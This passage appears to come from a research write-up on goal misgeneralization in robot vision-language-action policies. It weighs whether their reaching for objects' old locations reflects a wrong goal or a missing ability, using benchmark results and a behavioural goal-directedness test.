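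Langosco and colleagues' definition is easier to meet. They allow that the CoinRun agent might not recognise a coin in an unusual place. They also examined the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, and found its estimates were about the same with and without a coin in view. The agent demonstrably kept the ability to get through a level. π0 also keeps the ability to reach and grasp, and it completed most trials of a two-armed task with a displaced cube when an outside model located the cube. By this standard, π0 can have a wrong goal even if it can't find the object.

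The same doubt applies to single objects. PSG never got π0.5 to reach the swapped BBQ sauce, whose name doesn't reliably draw attention to it. But when the sauce had moved only 12 cm to an empty place, PSG raised the reach rate from 50% to 100%. The name may have some influence at short range, or local tracking may have been able to find the bottle once the bias toward the old place was weaker.

### Failures after the reach

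Some abilities do get worse when objects are moved. With everything in its usual place, π0.5 reached the item in all 200 Object episodes and completed 196 of them. After LIBERO-PRO's swaps, it completed 75% of the Object episodes in which it reached the item, and only 44% of the Goal episodes in which it did so.

With PSG, π0.5 reached the target but failed the task in 236 Goal episodes. Of these, 149 came from tasks that none of the ten methods compared ever completed, so some of those tasks may be impossible, or at least beyond every current method. The other 87 failures probably show weaknesses in grasping, carrying or placing.

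A fumbled grasp at the right object can't explain why the gripper first closes on a different one. The same policy can head for the wrong place in one episode and fail from lack of ability in the next.

### Whether an imitator has a goal

VLAs learn by matching recorded actions, so they may not have a goal that could be wrong. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that goals and capabilities are hard to separate in supervised learning, which includes imitation. In reinforcement learning, the reward at least defines an intended goal.

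They propose a test based on behaviour alone. It asks whether a path τ is more probable if it comes from something pursuing a goal or from a fixed rule that pursues nothing:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

R is a possible goal, d is a possible fixed rule, and η gives the prior weight of each. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if p_agent is larger on average than the corresponding probability for fixed rules. Langosco and colleagues calculated both probabilities for paths in a small grid. Lower values in the table mean a more probable path.

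| Behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |
| Goes to the goal's old location | 14.1 | 30 |
| Follows a memorised route and gets stuck from a new start | 72 | 69 |

A policy that heads for the old location counts as goal-directed, but one that follows a memorised route doesn't. Calculating goal-directedness quickly becomes intractable in complex environments, so only a rough comparison is possible for a robot arm. π0.5 corrects its movement toward a displaced substitute object, which looks more like pursuing a goal than replaying a route. π0 seems less flexible, since in LIBERO-Plus it usually failed when only the arm's starting pose changed. That change is close to the grid test that exposes a memorised route. However, the result is a success rate and doesn't show where the arm went, so the arm may still have gone to the right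 place in some failed episodes.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) instead uses the term "internally-represented goals" for learned representations that play a role like that of a reward model, even in a policy that doesn't plan. Li's text latents and the internal states that Chen and colleagues transferred between tasks do influence where the arm goes, but so would the entries in a lookup table from instructions to movements. These experiments support calling the old location a goal in the behavioural sense, but they leave open whether the policy has an internally-represented goal.

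### Differences by policy and distance

Goal misgeneralization best describes π0.5 when it can identify an object but the object has moved a distance at which the policy still usually reaches for the old location. On the Object suite's grid of new locations, PSG roughly quadrupled how often π0.5 reached for objects that had moved 20 to 30 cm, so the policy had usable information about many of these objects but normally went elsewhere. When objects had moved less than 20 cm, π0.5 usually reached them without PSG, so there was little misgeneralization to explain.

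Beyond 30 cm, the evidence for retained ability is weaker. Even with PSG, π0.5 rarely reached the items on the same grid. An artificial push toward the true position got the arm to most distant Goal targets, but the push supplied information about the object's position that the policy may lack. π0, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA go to the old place more consistently than π0.5 and show less sign of being able to find the object. Their behaviour fits the definition of Langosco and colleagues better than that of Shah and colleagues. Episodes without coherent movement, which made up over a quarter of GR00T-N1.7's labelled Goal tests, are capability failures under both definitions.

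Whether we call the failure a wrong goal or a missing ability affects which improvements we should expect to help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that a change that normally improves generalization can make matters worse when the goal is wrong, because the system pursues that goal more competently. If a policy heads for the soup's old location, better grasping would put the butter in the basket more often.
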